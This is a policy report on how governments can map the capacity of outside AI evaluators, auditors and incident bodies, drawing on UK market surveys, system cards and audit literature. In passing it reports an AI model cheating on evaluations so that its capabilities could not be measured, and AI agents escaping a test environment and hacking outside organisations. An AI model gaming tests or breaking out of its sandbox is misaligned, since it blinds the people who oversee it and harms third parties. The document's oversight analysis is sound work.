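# Assessing the capacity of independent AI evaluators, auditors and incident-reporting bodies

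## What governments need to know about outside evaluators, auditors and incident bodies

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, test those models themselves before release. Outside organisations, including nonprofits, consultancies, university groups and government institutes, now also test the models, audit the companies or collect reports of what went wrong. Governments increasingly want to rely on these organisations. A ministry that plans to do so has to find out which ones exist, what work each can do and how much, and whether the companies they check have influence over them. A capacity map is a structured record of the answers.

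British officials use "AI assurance" to describe much of this work. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a white paper from a nonprofit that works with industry, academia and civil society, defines it as "measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems". The term covers jobs that need different people.

### Testing, auditing and handling incidents

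A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model by giving it questions or tasks and analysing its responses. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. In June 2026, METR reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure the model's capabilities (Uppsala University, 2026). This finding is about the model and does not establish whether OpenAI had broken a rule or a promise.

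An AI auditor checks a system or a company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. In a neighbouring field, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, by a firm with no conflict of interest. The auditor starts from a list of legal duties and looks for evidence that the service meets them. Someone who is very good at getting a model to write malware may never have searched a company's governance records for this kind of evidence.

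An incident-reporting organisation, public or private, receives, collects, analyses or investigates reports of AI failures and harms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A body that received those reports would have to establish what happened in each case and warn anyone else who was exposed. An evaluator under contract to one of the three companies could easily miss that all of them had suffered much the same failure. An incident-reporting body would be well placed to notice this, although it can learn only about failures that somebody reports.

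Some organisations do more than one of these jobs, so a map has to record activities rather than sort organisations into types.

Product assessors also classify assessments by the assessor's stake in the result. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product examines it, such as a bank testing a model before buying it. A third-party assessor neither supplies the product nor intends to use it. Government bodies can be second or third parties, since a defence ministry testing a model it means to buy is a second party and a safety institute testing the same model for the public is a third party.

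Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between inside and outside assessment. A developer knows its own systems but has a reason to judge them favorably. Outsiders may be free of that conflict, but they often lack the access they need to assess the risk. A big customer may be able to negotiate good access, but it will use that access to answer its own questions. A bank worried about leaked account data, for example, has little reason to ask whether the model helps people make pathogens.

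### Why demand rose in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called on companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They called on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluation.

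*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) cites the Finnish foreign ministry as saying that nearly 30 countries supported an international statement on independent evaluation, evidently this one, by early October. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), but attendance does not show that their countries endorsed the statement.

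The statement is not binding. It creates no testing regime and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also gives no measure for "qualified", "sufficient" or "trusted", the words that matter most for a planner.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a second text, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers who signed committed to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. That wording leaves developers considerable room to decide when to bring in an outsider. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News'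 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such a text will never work without regulators and people to follow up. He was arguing for regulation, but his remark also raises the question of where those people would come from.

Some of the new demand is stronger because rules or company commitments back it. California, Illinois and the European Union have audit rules, several jurisdictions require incident reports, and six American companies promised in a White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

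The supply question is harder for most of the signatories because the leading developers are based in other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent from the September statement. Britain, France and Japan later signed in Paris, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not. A government such as Finland's or Canada's is therefore asking for tests of models that foreign companies control. Uppsala University makes a related point about Sweden, which cannot build frontier models on its own. It says the strongest cyber capability available to Europe comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. Access for testing could be just as easy to withdraw.

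### Who needs a capacity map, and for which decision

AI safety and security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models or study their risks, have to choose which tests to run with their own staff and which to buy in or share with another country. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway intend to exchange good practice in testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This exchange would be more useful if each side knew what work the other's domestic evaluators could take on.

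Before a standards agency decides how competent and independent assessors must be, it needs to know how many existing organisations would meet each standard it is considering. If the requirements are too lax, the assessors' reports will be of little use, but if they are very strict, there may be nobody eligible to write them. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described this dilemma in a 2024 report on AI accountability and warned that demand for assessors who are both qualified and rigorously independent could outstrip supply.

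A company that misses an audit deadline may tell a market regulator that no auditor was available, and the regulator has to judge whether that is true. Databricks, a data and AI company, made an early version of this argument when it told NTIA that the audit ecosystem was not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits. Databricks had an obvious interest in saying this, but it may have been right, and only a count of auditors could have settled the question.

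An emergency office needs something like a contact list. When an AI agent is running out of control in someone's network, the office has to know which organisation can start work that day and whether it already has permission to examine the model involved.

A legislature drafting an audit duty must decide when it starts and what it covers. If the duty begins before there are enough auditors, the result is either widespread non-compliance or a rush of superficial reports. Waiting for more auditors is also a problem, because audit firms have little reason to hire until companies are required to buy audits.

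### Six questions about capacity

"Capacity" sounds like a single quantity. For these decisions it breaks into six questions:

1. Does the organisation exist, and does it offer this work now?
2. Is it competent in the risk domain concerned?
3. How much can it complete in a given period?
4. What access do developers give it?
5. Is it independent of the company it would check?
6. Can it keep going, and can it respond at short notice?

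Finding out which assurance providers exist is harder than it looks. Partnership on AI counts both fee-charging firms and independent researchers in universities and civil society as assurance providers, but a search of company registers would find mainly the firms.

Competence in assessing one risk does not carry over to another. Jefferson Public Radio cites guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and should also examine incentives inside the company. Few organisations will have all of that expertise in-house. Brundage and colleagues suggest filling the gaps through subcontracting and consortia, so a map of capacity should show whose outside expertise each organisation relies on.

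An organisation's throughput is the number of evaluations, audits or investigations it completes in a period. Staff numbers are a poor guide to throughput because the work also needs test data and computing power, and NTIA found outsiders short of both. Skilled people are also scarce. Anthropic told NTIA that talent is concentrated inside private AI laboratories, which leaves less for independent evaluation.

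Outside assessors' access ranges from using the public product to examining the model's internals and training records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out material deception by the company only at the top level. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. If they are right, no auditor can currently offer a ministry an audit capable of detecting a developer's lies.

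Evaluators' independence depends on access as well as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms. The consulting firm Accenture, which is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with the company to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. Neither fact shows that anyone has softened a finding, but a map of evaluators needs an independence entry for each developer, because a firm with a stake in one company may have none in its rival.

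The last question is whether an organisation can keep assessing systems over time and do it quickly. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An organisation that can do one good assessment and then runs out of grant money is therefore of limited use. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

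### A sample entry

The organisation in this table, Tarnwick Labs, is invented, and so are its figures. Developers A, B and C stand for three frontier developers.

| Question | Field | Entry for Tarnwick Labs, 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Legal form and services | Dutch nonprofit; tests models; does no company audits and takes no incident reports |
| Competence | Risk domains, with evidence | Cybersecurity: seven published reports. Biology: only through two specialists at a university laboratory |
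| Amount | Qualified staff | 8 evaluators |
| Amount | Effort for one full cyber evaluation | 4 evaluators for 20 business days |
| Amount | Throughput, past 12 months | 11 evaluations, 4 of them with reduced scope |
| Amount | Existing commitments | 2 full evaluations a quarter until June 2027 |
| Access | Agreements with developers | A and B: unreleased models, no training records or staff interviews. C: none |
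| Independence | Funding and other ties | Foundation grants and fees; consultancy work for A until March 2026 |
| Continuity and speed | Reserves and earliest start | Seven months of reserves; can start in 10 business days; no night or weekend cover |
| Reliability of the entry | Source and next check | Staff and commitments: Tarnwick's own word. Reports: public. Next check: February 2027, or sooner if an agreement changes |

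The bottom row is easy to leave out, but without it a reader cannot tell whether somebody verified a figure or Tarnwick reported it itself, or when to stop trusting the figure.

### Nominal and usable capacity

Nominal capacity is the work an organisation could do if all its qualified staff were free and had the access they need. With about 60 working days in a quarter, Tarnwick's eight evaluators have 480 person-days. A full cyber evaluation takes 80 person-days, so Tarnwick's nominal capacity is six evaluations a quarter.

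Usable capacity is what remains after subtracting existing commitments, conflicts of interest and missing access. Suppose a ministry wants two evaluations for each of the three developers in one quarter. Tarnwick can do six a quarter but has already promised two to others, leaving four. If the ministry bars assessors from evaluating any developer they have worked for in the past 12 months, Tarnwick cannot evaluate A's models, because it has consulted for A. It cannot evaluate C's either, because it has no access agreement with C. The ministry gets only the two evaluations of B's models, and two of Tarnwick's slots go unused. Hiring more evaluators would not change that result, but an access agreement with C would raise the total to four evaluations.

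Usable capacity therefore depends on which developer the ministry wants examined and how long that developer gives access to its model. If B offers its model for only five business days, all eight of Tarnwick's people can complete at most 40 person-days of work, half of a full evaluation.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It cut the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days, NPR reported. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had the expertise and an agreement with the developer, but it got only a fifth of that time. A tally of completed evaluations would count its assessment the same as one that had the full 20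 days.

Adding up entries can also overstate total capacity. If two of Tarnwick's competitors also rely on the university laboratory for biology, all three entries can be accurate, but a planner who sums them will count the same two specialists three times.

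## Counting firms: national market surveys

A government that wants to map capacity can start by counting the companies that already sell AI assurance. In November 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) also covers who buys assurance and how fast the market might grow, so it is a good case for examining what a planner can learn from a market survey.

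### How the British study worked

DSIT combined research from three contractors. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, analysed the market. DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders online across seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders from driverless vehicles, financial services and recruitment. Thinks, a research agency, ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

The 1,347 survey responses came from people in industries that develop or use AI, not from assurance suppliers. DG Cities asked them how well they understood assurance and the rules that apply to them, so their answers are evidence about demand for assurance. The supplier figures depend on Frontier's analysis.

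The government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2023), lists an AI assurance contract with Frontier worth £159,725 that ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. The notice does not name the study, but the supplier, subject and dates match it. Imperial College London dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024. If that date is right, the figures were about six months old when DSIT published them and about two and a half years old by late 2026.

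Frontier first had to find the firms, because no official list exists. Britain classifies companies by industry code, but DSIT's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* notes that AI activity has no code of its own. Researchers therefore search for AI firms using what companies publish about themselves.

DSIT's main report gives the results of Frontier's search but not the search rules. Frontier's economic assessment is a separate DSIT annex. An earlier Frontier project shows the general technique, though Frontier may have searched differently in 2024. For the Open Data Institute (ODI), Frontier Economics (2021) and the data company glass.ai counted British firms in data assurance, a neighbouring market. According to the ODI's *Data assurance market*, the researchers used software to read the websites of more than two million British businesses, together with news, social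 media, events and records from Companies House, the company register.

A web search of this kind finds firms by the words they use to describe themselves. It can therefore include a consultancy that lists "responsible AI" among forty other services but has never tested a model, and it may miss a small team that breaks into AI systems for a living but calls itself a cybersecurity company. DSIT commissioned a separate study of that market, *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, and a planner would need to compare the two lists firm by firm. The data assurance search found 890 firms with 30,000 staff, according to an independent report published by the UK government. Some of those firms probably sell AI assurance too, so adding 890 to 524 would count them twice.

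DSIT sorted the 524 firms into four groups:

| Group | Firms | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialists, with assurance as part of their core offering | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

DSIT left out nonprofits, universities and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services. That makes sense for a market study, but it is a serious gap for anyone looking for frontier evaluators. The 524 firms would not include a British counterpart of METR or SecureBio, or the government's AI Security Institute.

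Frontier valued the market by estimating its gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. If an assurance firm bills £1 million and spends £300,000 on computing power and other supplies, its GVA is £700,000. GVA is therefore smaller than revenue, but *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), by the accountants' institute ICAEW, mistakenly described the £1.01 billion as "estimated revenues". The total also depends on how analysts decide what share of a firm's value comes from assurance when the firm does other work too.

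### What the totals conceal

DSIT reported that specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The other 4%, about 500 people, work at 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of between two and three per firm. These firms make up about 41% of the count, so the number of firms is a poor measure of capacity.

The specialists contribute about £360 million of the GVA, an average of £4.3 million each. At the market-wide GVA of about £80,000 per worker, the average specialist would have more than 50 staff. But DSIT describes the specialists as mostly microbusinesses, which have fewer than ten staff, and small or medium-sized companies. A few larger specialists therefore probably account for much of the total, and losing one of them would matter far more than losing one of 84 equal firms.

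The workforce figure also looks high compared with employment in the AI industry as a whole. DSIT's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024* put employment in the British AI sector at 64,539 in 2023, and the assurance workforce is equal to nearly a fifth of that. It is hard to believe that so many people were checking AI systems for a living. The figure is probably high because the 2024 assurance study defines assurance broadly: it counts advice, training and help with internal procedures as well as technical tools. This is only a rough check, though, because the two studies may not cover the same firms.

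DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives two different figures for the size of the market. In the foreword, a minister wrote that over 524 companies operated in it. The introduction gives "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" and attributes this figure to the November 2024 analysis, but the 2024 report does not contain it. The 161 may be the firms among the 524 that are based in Britain, with the rest being foreign companies that sell there. If so, a planner who wants assessors under British jurisdiction has fewer than a third of the total to choose from. DSIT would need to confirm this interpretation before anyone relied on it.

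The 2024 report also compares its 84 specialists with 17 in the government's 2023 AI sector study, and DSIT concludes that the number grew significantly in two years. Some of that growth is probably real, but the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, while Frontier looked specifically for assurance firms, and a targeted search will usually find more of them. Measuring growth properly would require running the same search twice.

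### The forecasts for 2035

The 2024 report forecasts £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035. The figure of over £18.8 billion came ten months later, in the minister's foreword to the roadmap.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains the lower figure. Frontier assumed that the market would go on growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remained. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the annual growth rate g has to satisfy

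1.01 × (1 + g)^11 = 6.53

which gives a rate of about 18.5%. Reaching £18.8 billion takes about 30.5% a year over the same eleven years. At 10% a year the market would be worth only £2.9 billion. Small differences in the assumed rate therefore lead to very different markets in 2035, and five years of data from a new industry are a weak basis for choosing among them.

The minister gave the £18.8 billion figure on the condition that "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". DSIT treats assurance as a derivative product, meaning that demand for it rises as AI use rises. That is plausible, but independent assessors might not get the extra work, because companies could do more of their own checking or buy software that does it for them. The foreword does not explain how removing the barriers would nearly triple the lower forecast.

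Frontier identified four barriers in the assurance market itself. One is information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other, as when a buyer cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Another is positive externalities, which are benefits to people who do not pay for them. If an evaluation stops a dangerous release, the whole public gains, so a developer on its own will buy too little evaluation. The other two are uncertainty about where the AI market is heading and coordination failure, where firms wait for each other to settle on common practices. The externality problem seems especially important for frontier models, because so much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, and more AI adoption would not fix it.

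DSIT also estimated a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between the market's current turnover and what buyers might spend. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom. More importantly for a planner, the gap measures spending rather than the number of evaluations. If a shortage of skilled evaluators doubled their fees, turnover would rise with no increase in evaluations.

Other forecasts use wider definitions. *Assuring Growth*, a policy memo in which Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recommend that the British government help build up the industry, cites modelling that puts the global market for AI assurance technology at $276 billion by 2030. That figure covers auditing, security, authentication and tools for aligning AI systems with human intentions. Much of the spending could go to products that involve no independent judgement of a frontier model.

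### Is Britain's market really larger for its size?

DSIT says that Britain's assurance market is bigger relative to its 2023 GDP than those of the United States, Germany and France. The main report gives no market figures for the other three countries, so readers cannot check the comparison from it.

At market exchange rates, American GDP in 2023 was roughly eight times Britain's, Germany's was about a third larger and France's about a tenth smaller. For Britain's £1.01 billion to be the largest share of GDP, the American market would have to be smaller than about £8 billion, the German one smaller than about £1.35 billion and the French one smaller than about £0.9 billion. None of this is implausible. But the claim would hold even if the American market were seven times the size of Britain's, and a ministry trying to hire evaluators cares about how many there are, wherever they are based.

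The comparison may also depend on vocabulary. DSIT found that people in finance preferred "AI risk management" to "AI assurance", that people in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI", and that the American standards agency NIST also uses "AI risk management". If Frontier used British keywords to search for foreign firms, it would have missed companies doing the same work under another name. A fair comparison would need to search with the terms professionals use in each country, including German and French ones, and apply the same rule for nonprofits everywhere.

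No comparable national count seems to exist for any of the three, apart from whatever estimates Frontier made for its ranking. Until someone repeats the count abroad, the claim is best treated as one consultancy's estimate.

### From 524 firms to a frontier evaluation

A British minister could not use the number of specialists to work out how many of these firms could test a new frontier model before its release. Excluding developers, diversified firms and in-house adopters leaves 84 specialists, or 16% of the total. That count includes firms that have never tested a general-purpose model, and it leaves out all the nonprofits and any diversified firm with a good testing team.

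DSIT's other findings suggest that many of the 84 do different work. Specialists mainly serve customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. DSIT cites a study by Britain's digital regulators, which found that smaller providers tend to offer hands-off audits of governance, while larger ones offer audits of a system's whole lifecycle. In the DG Cities survey, 94% of business leaders were familiar with performance testing, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. Firms build the skills their customers ask for, and most of these customers were not asking for red teaming of frontier models.

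To answer the minister, an official would have to put each organisation through a series of filters:

| Filter | What DSIT published in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Tests models for clients, beyond giving advice or training | Two broad kinds of service, with no number of firms for either |
| Has tested general-purpose models | No figure |
| Has proven skill in the risk concerned, such as biology or cybersecurity | No figure |
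| Is independent of the model's developer | Separate totals for developers and in-house adopters, but no client lists |
| Has access to the model before release, or could get it | A general finding that outsiders lack access |
| Can keep model secrets and dangerous test material secure | No figure |
| Has qualified staff free when the model arrives | Total staff, without their skills or commitments |

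Even a percentage for each filter would not show how many firms pass all seven. If exactly half of the 84 specialists passed each filter, and passing one had no bearing on passing another, the expected number passing all seven would be 84 × (1/2)^7, or about 0.7. If the same 42 firms passed every filter, the number would be 42. The true number is probably in between, because a firm that has tested general-purpose models is more likely to have access and secure computers. To learn whether the country has dozens of frontier evaluators or none, an official needs a record of which filters each firm passes.

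Being on the market is also poor evidence of competence. DSIT found no system in Britain for checking that assurance products and services actually identify and reduce harm, and no fully active certification scheme. It cited a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics. That share applies to tools rather than firms, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 524 firms are competent.

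The count is more useful as a list of places to look. An official could write to the 84 specialists and the 182 diversified firms, ask each one about the seven filters, and request a past report as proof. Nonprofits and universities would need a separate search. This approach would take far less work than starting from every company in Britain, and it would produce a first draft of a capacity map.

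### What the 2025 roadmap did with the findings

In its 2024 report, DSIT promised a roadmap for independent assurance by the end of that year. It published the roadmap on 3 September 2025, about eight months late. In the roadmap, DSIT acknowledged that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market and struggle to find people with the full range of skills they need and to get information about the systems they assess. It also announced four actions.

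The first was to convene a consortium, including professional bodies and organisations from Britain's standards and accreditation system, to work towards an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium was to lay the groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics. A certification or registration scheme for individuals could follow, possibly starting with auditors. For the time being, DSIT preferred this to certifying assurance processes or accrediting firms.

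DSIT and the consortium were also to write a skills and competencies framework. The mix of skills that assurance work requires is still unclear, and DSIT said it would use the framework to judge whether there are enough training courses. If every provider used the framework to describe its staff, planners could also count the people who can test for biological risk without having to interpret each firm's job titles.

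The consortium was to map what information assessors need from their customers for each type of service. DSIT planned to turn this into best-practice guidelines and consider later how to implement them. The guidelines might help an auditor whose client is willing to share information but does not know what to provide, though they would be much less useful to an evaluator facing a frontier developer that prefers not to give access to its model.

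The last of the four actions, and the closest to frontier testing, was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI systems. Applications were due to open in spring 2026. The fund is about 1% of the market's estimated annual GVA and pays for developing new methods, so it would not by itself keep a team of evaluators available.

It is unconfirmed whether the fund opened on time or the consortium finished its first-year tasks by late 2026, so a planner should not yet count any of the four actions as added capacity. None of them would count suppliers again or measure how many assessments those suppliers complete. Even if DSIT completed all four, a minister would still need the firm-by-firm enquiry to find out who could test the next frontier model.

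## Tracing evaluators through published documents

DSIT's count left out the nonprofits and government institutes that do much of the outside testing of frontier models, but a researcher can identify a good part of the field from published documents. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards and may credit outsiders who took part. Evaluators publish reports and lists of funders, and academics publish audit methods.

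### From system cards to evaluators and funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. It counted 519 evaluations, about seven per card, and 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they help evaluate.

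The remaining 32% comes to about 166 evaluations, a little over two per card. These may not all be independent tests, because "not internal" could include testing by a government institute, work by a paid contractor, or a test that a developer and an outsider built together. A planner would need the breakdown, which is unconfirmed, before using the figure.

Attributing an evaluation means establishing who designed the test, who ran it and who paid. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, warns that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred. For example, Anthropic's cyber testing included 23 private hacking challenges that it developed with Irregular, a security firm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If Anthropic ran the challenges itself, researchers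 could reasonably disagree about whether to call the evaluation internal or credit it to Irregular.

Funding is just as much of a complication. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owns the questions and can see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. A FrontierMath score in an OpenAI system card would therefore come from an outside organization's test that OpenAI paid for.

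To fill in the funder column, the researcher has to match dates as well as names. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. That money cannot have paid for an evaluation in a 2025 system card. The list also omits donors who gave less than $70,000.

METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter and charge for the use of their models. A researcher who counts these gifts as funding would record at least three developers as funders of METR's risk assessments, while one who counts only cash would record none.

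Comparing the cards with evaluators' own lists would reveal evaluations that a developer left out. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists dated evaluation reports, including those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, and marks partnerships with developers. The comparison would be easier if everyone reported the same facts. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template with six kinds of information: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review.

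### Comparing funding with chance

The ICML study also found that funding was concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that this concentration was significantly greater than random allocation would produce. Even random allocation produces some concentration, so a test has to compare the observed level with the level expected by chance.

Suppose that 12 outside evaluations each have one funder, that there are six funders, and that one of them backs seven of the evaluations. If every evaluation were equally likely to get any of the six, the probability that some funder would back at least seven is

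6 × Σ C(12, k) (1/6)^k (5/6)^(12−k), summed from k = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.008

The sum is the probability for one named funder. Multiplying it by six gives the probability for any of the six, since two funders cannot both have seven out of 12. A result this concentrated would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries, so a researcher would reject the hypothesis that funding was spread evenly at random. Real evaluations often have several funders, which makes it easier to have a computer randomly reassign the funders thousands of times and count how often the result is at least as concentrated as the real one.

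How surprising it is for one funder to back seven of the 12 evaluations depends on what "chance" means. If that funder has half of all the money, and evaluations go to funders in proportion to their budgets, the probability that it backs at least seven is about 39%, so the result would be unremarkable. Counting the seven evaluations separately also overstates the evidence if they are one team testing seven successive models on a single grant, because they then amount to one funding decision.

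For a planner, concentrated funding is mainly a continuity problem. If one foundation changed its priorities, several evaluators that look separate on a map could lose staff in the same year. Concentration does not by itself show bias.

### Current practice against a mature regime

System cards list evaluations but include little about the conditions under which evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues describe those conditions using nine dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, scale, independence and ecosystem maturity. For each, they compare practice in January 2026 with their vision of a mature regime. Four of the nine are most directly relevant to capacity.

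Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to undergo audits, but participation was voluntary and uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. They judge that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted audits at the highest assurance levels, but that broad coverage at the lower levels was probably achievable. They give no calculation for this judgement, which is the closest they come to a capacity estimate.

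The access dimension has four levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and study its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written chain of reasoning. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers related material, including training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions.

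Most evaluators had black-box access at best, and rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Even the deeper pilots known to Brundage and colleagues included only limited internal documentation and one staff interview. A mature auditing regime would give auditors the kind of access a trusted engineer inside the company has. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that most third-party evaluations still lacked access to developers' live internal systems.

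Poor access also uses up staff time. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate results halfway through an evaluation. An evaluator who has to start again will get credit for only one evaluation despite repeating the work.

In the mature regime, an evaluator is independent if its access and finances are secure whatever it finds. In January 2026, evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for future access and contract terms. Financial auditors face some of the same pressure, but mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly protect them.

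The available figures concern ecosystem maturity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI probably employs only a few hundred people full time. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deceptive behaviour by models, at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had substantially fewer resources. So nearly all the assurance workers in DSIT's British count must do something other than frontier safety testing.

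The field is also concentrated geographically. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, had eight founding members, all of them in the United States or Britain. A government elsewhere would probably have to hire foreign evaluators to test foreign companies' models.

Brundage and colleagues based part of this comparison on contributors' direct experience, which they used where they had no published source. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are among the evaluators under discussion, so they are well placed to know how negotiations over access go but also have an interest in more demand for audits. The staff figures come from public information and are easy to check, but claims about what evaluators "rarely, if ever" receive are harder to verify because the contracts are confidential. The gap is measured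 against a vision that no country has put into practice, so it cannot be converted into a number of missing auditors.

### Audit methods without auditors

Academic literature is another place to look for evaluators. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews writing on system-integration audits, which examine how an AI model works together with other software, other AI systems and the people around it. A hospital might feed patient summaries from a commercial language model into a second system that predicts clinical risk. Testing each system separately could miss an error that arises only when they work together. Ministries that put AI into public services will need people who can find such errors.

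Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024 for AI terms within three words of "audit" or a related word. They added 77 documents from their own collection, which brought the total to screen to 4,259. Reviewers voted on each document, discussed their disagreements, and kept 58.

Those 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins. Of the documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

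A published method shows that somebody has thought about how to do an audit, but not that a team has used the method, still exists or accepts clients. A capacity map that listed the 28 approaches as 28 available services would therefore be badly wrong.

Nearly three-quarters of the audits used an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to insiders' access to the data and the model. Even a cooperative client may be unable to give auditors this access. In an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

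The review is weaker evidence about how many auditors exist. Academic databases cover industry work poorly, and only about 5% of the documents were industry white papers. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems accounted for 29.3%. The search was also nearly two years old when the review came out in August 2026. A firm that began auditing integrated systems for banks in 2025 would be missing from the review even if it had published all its work.

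### What the documents miss

Some developers publish too little for a researcher to trace their evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, so a researcher can record that the work was done but not who did it. If two cards each mention an unnamed biology evaluator, there could be one organisation or two. A company that publishes no card adds nothing to the count, however many outside evaluators it hires.

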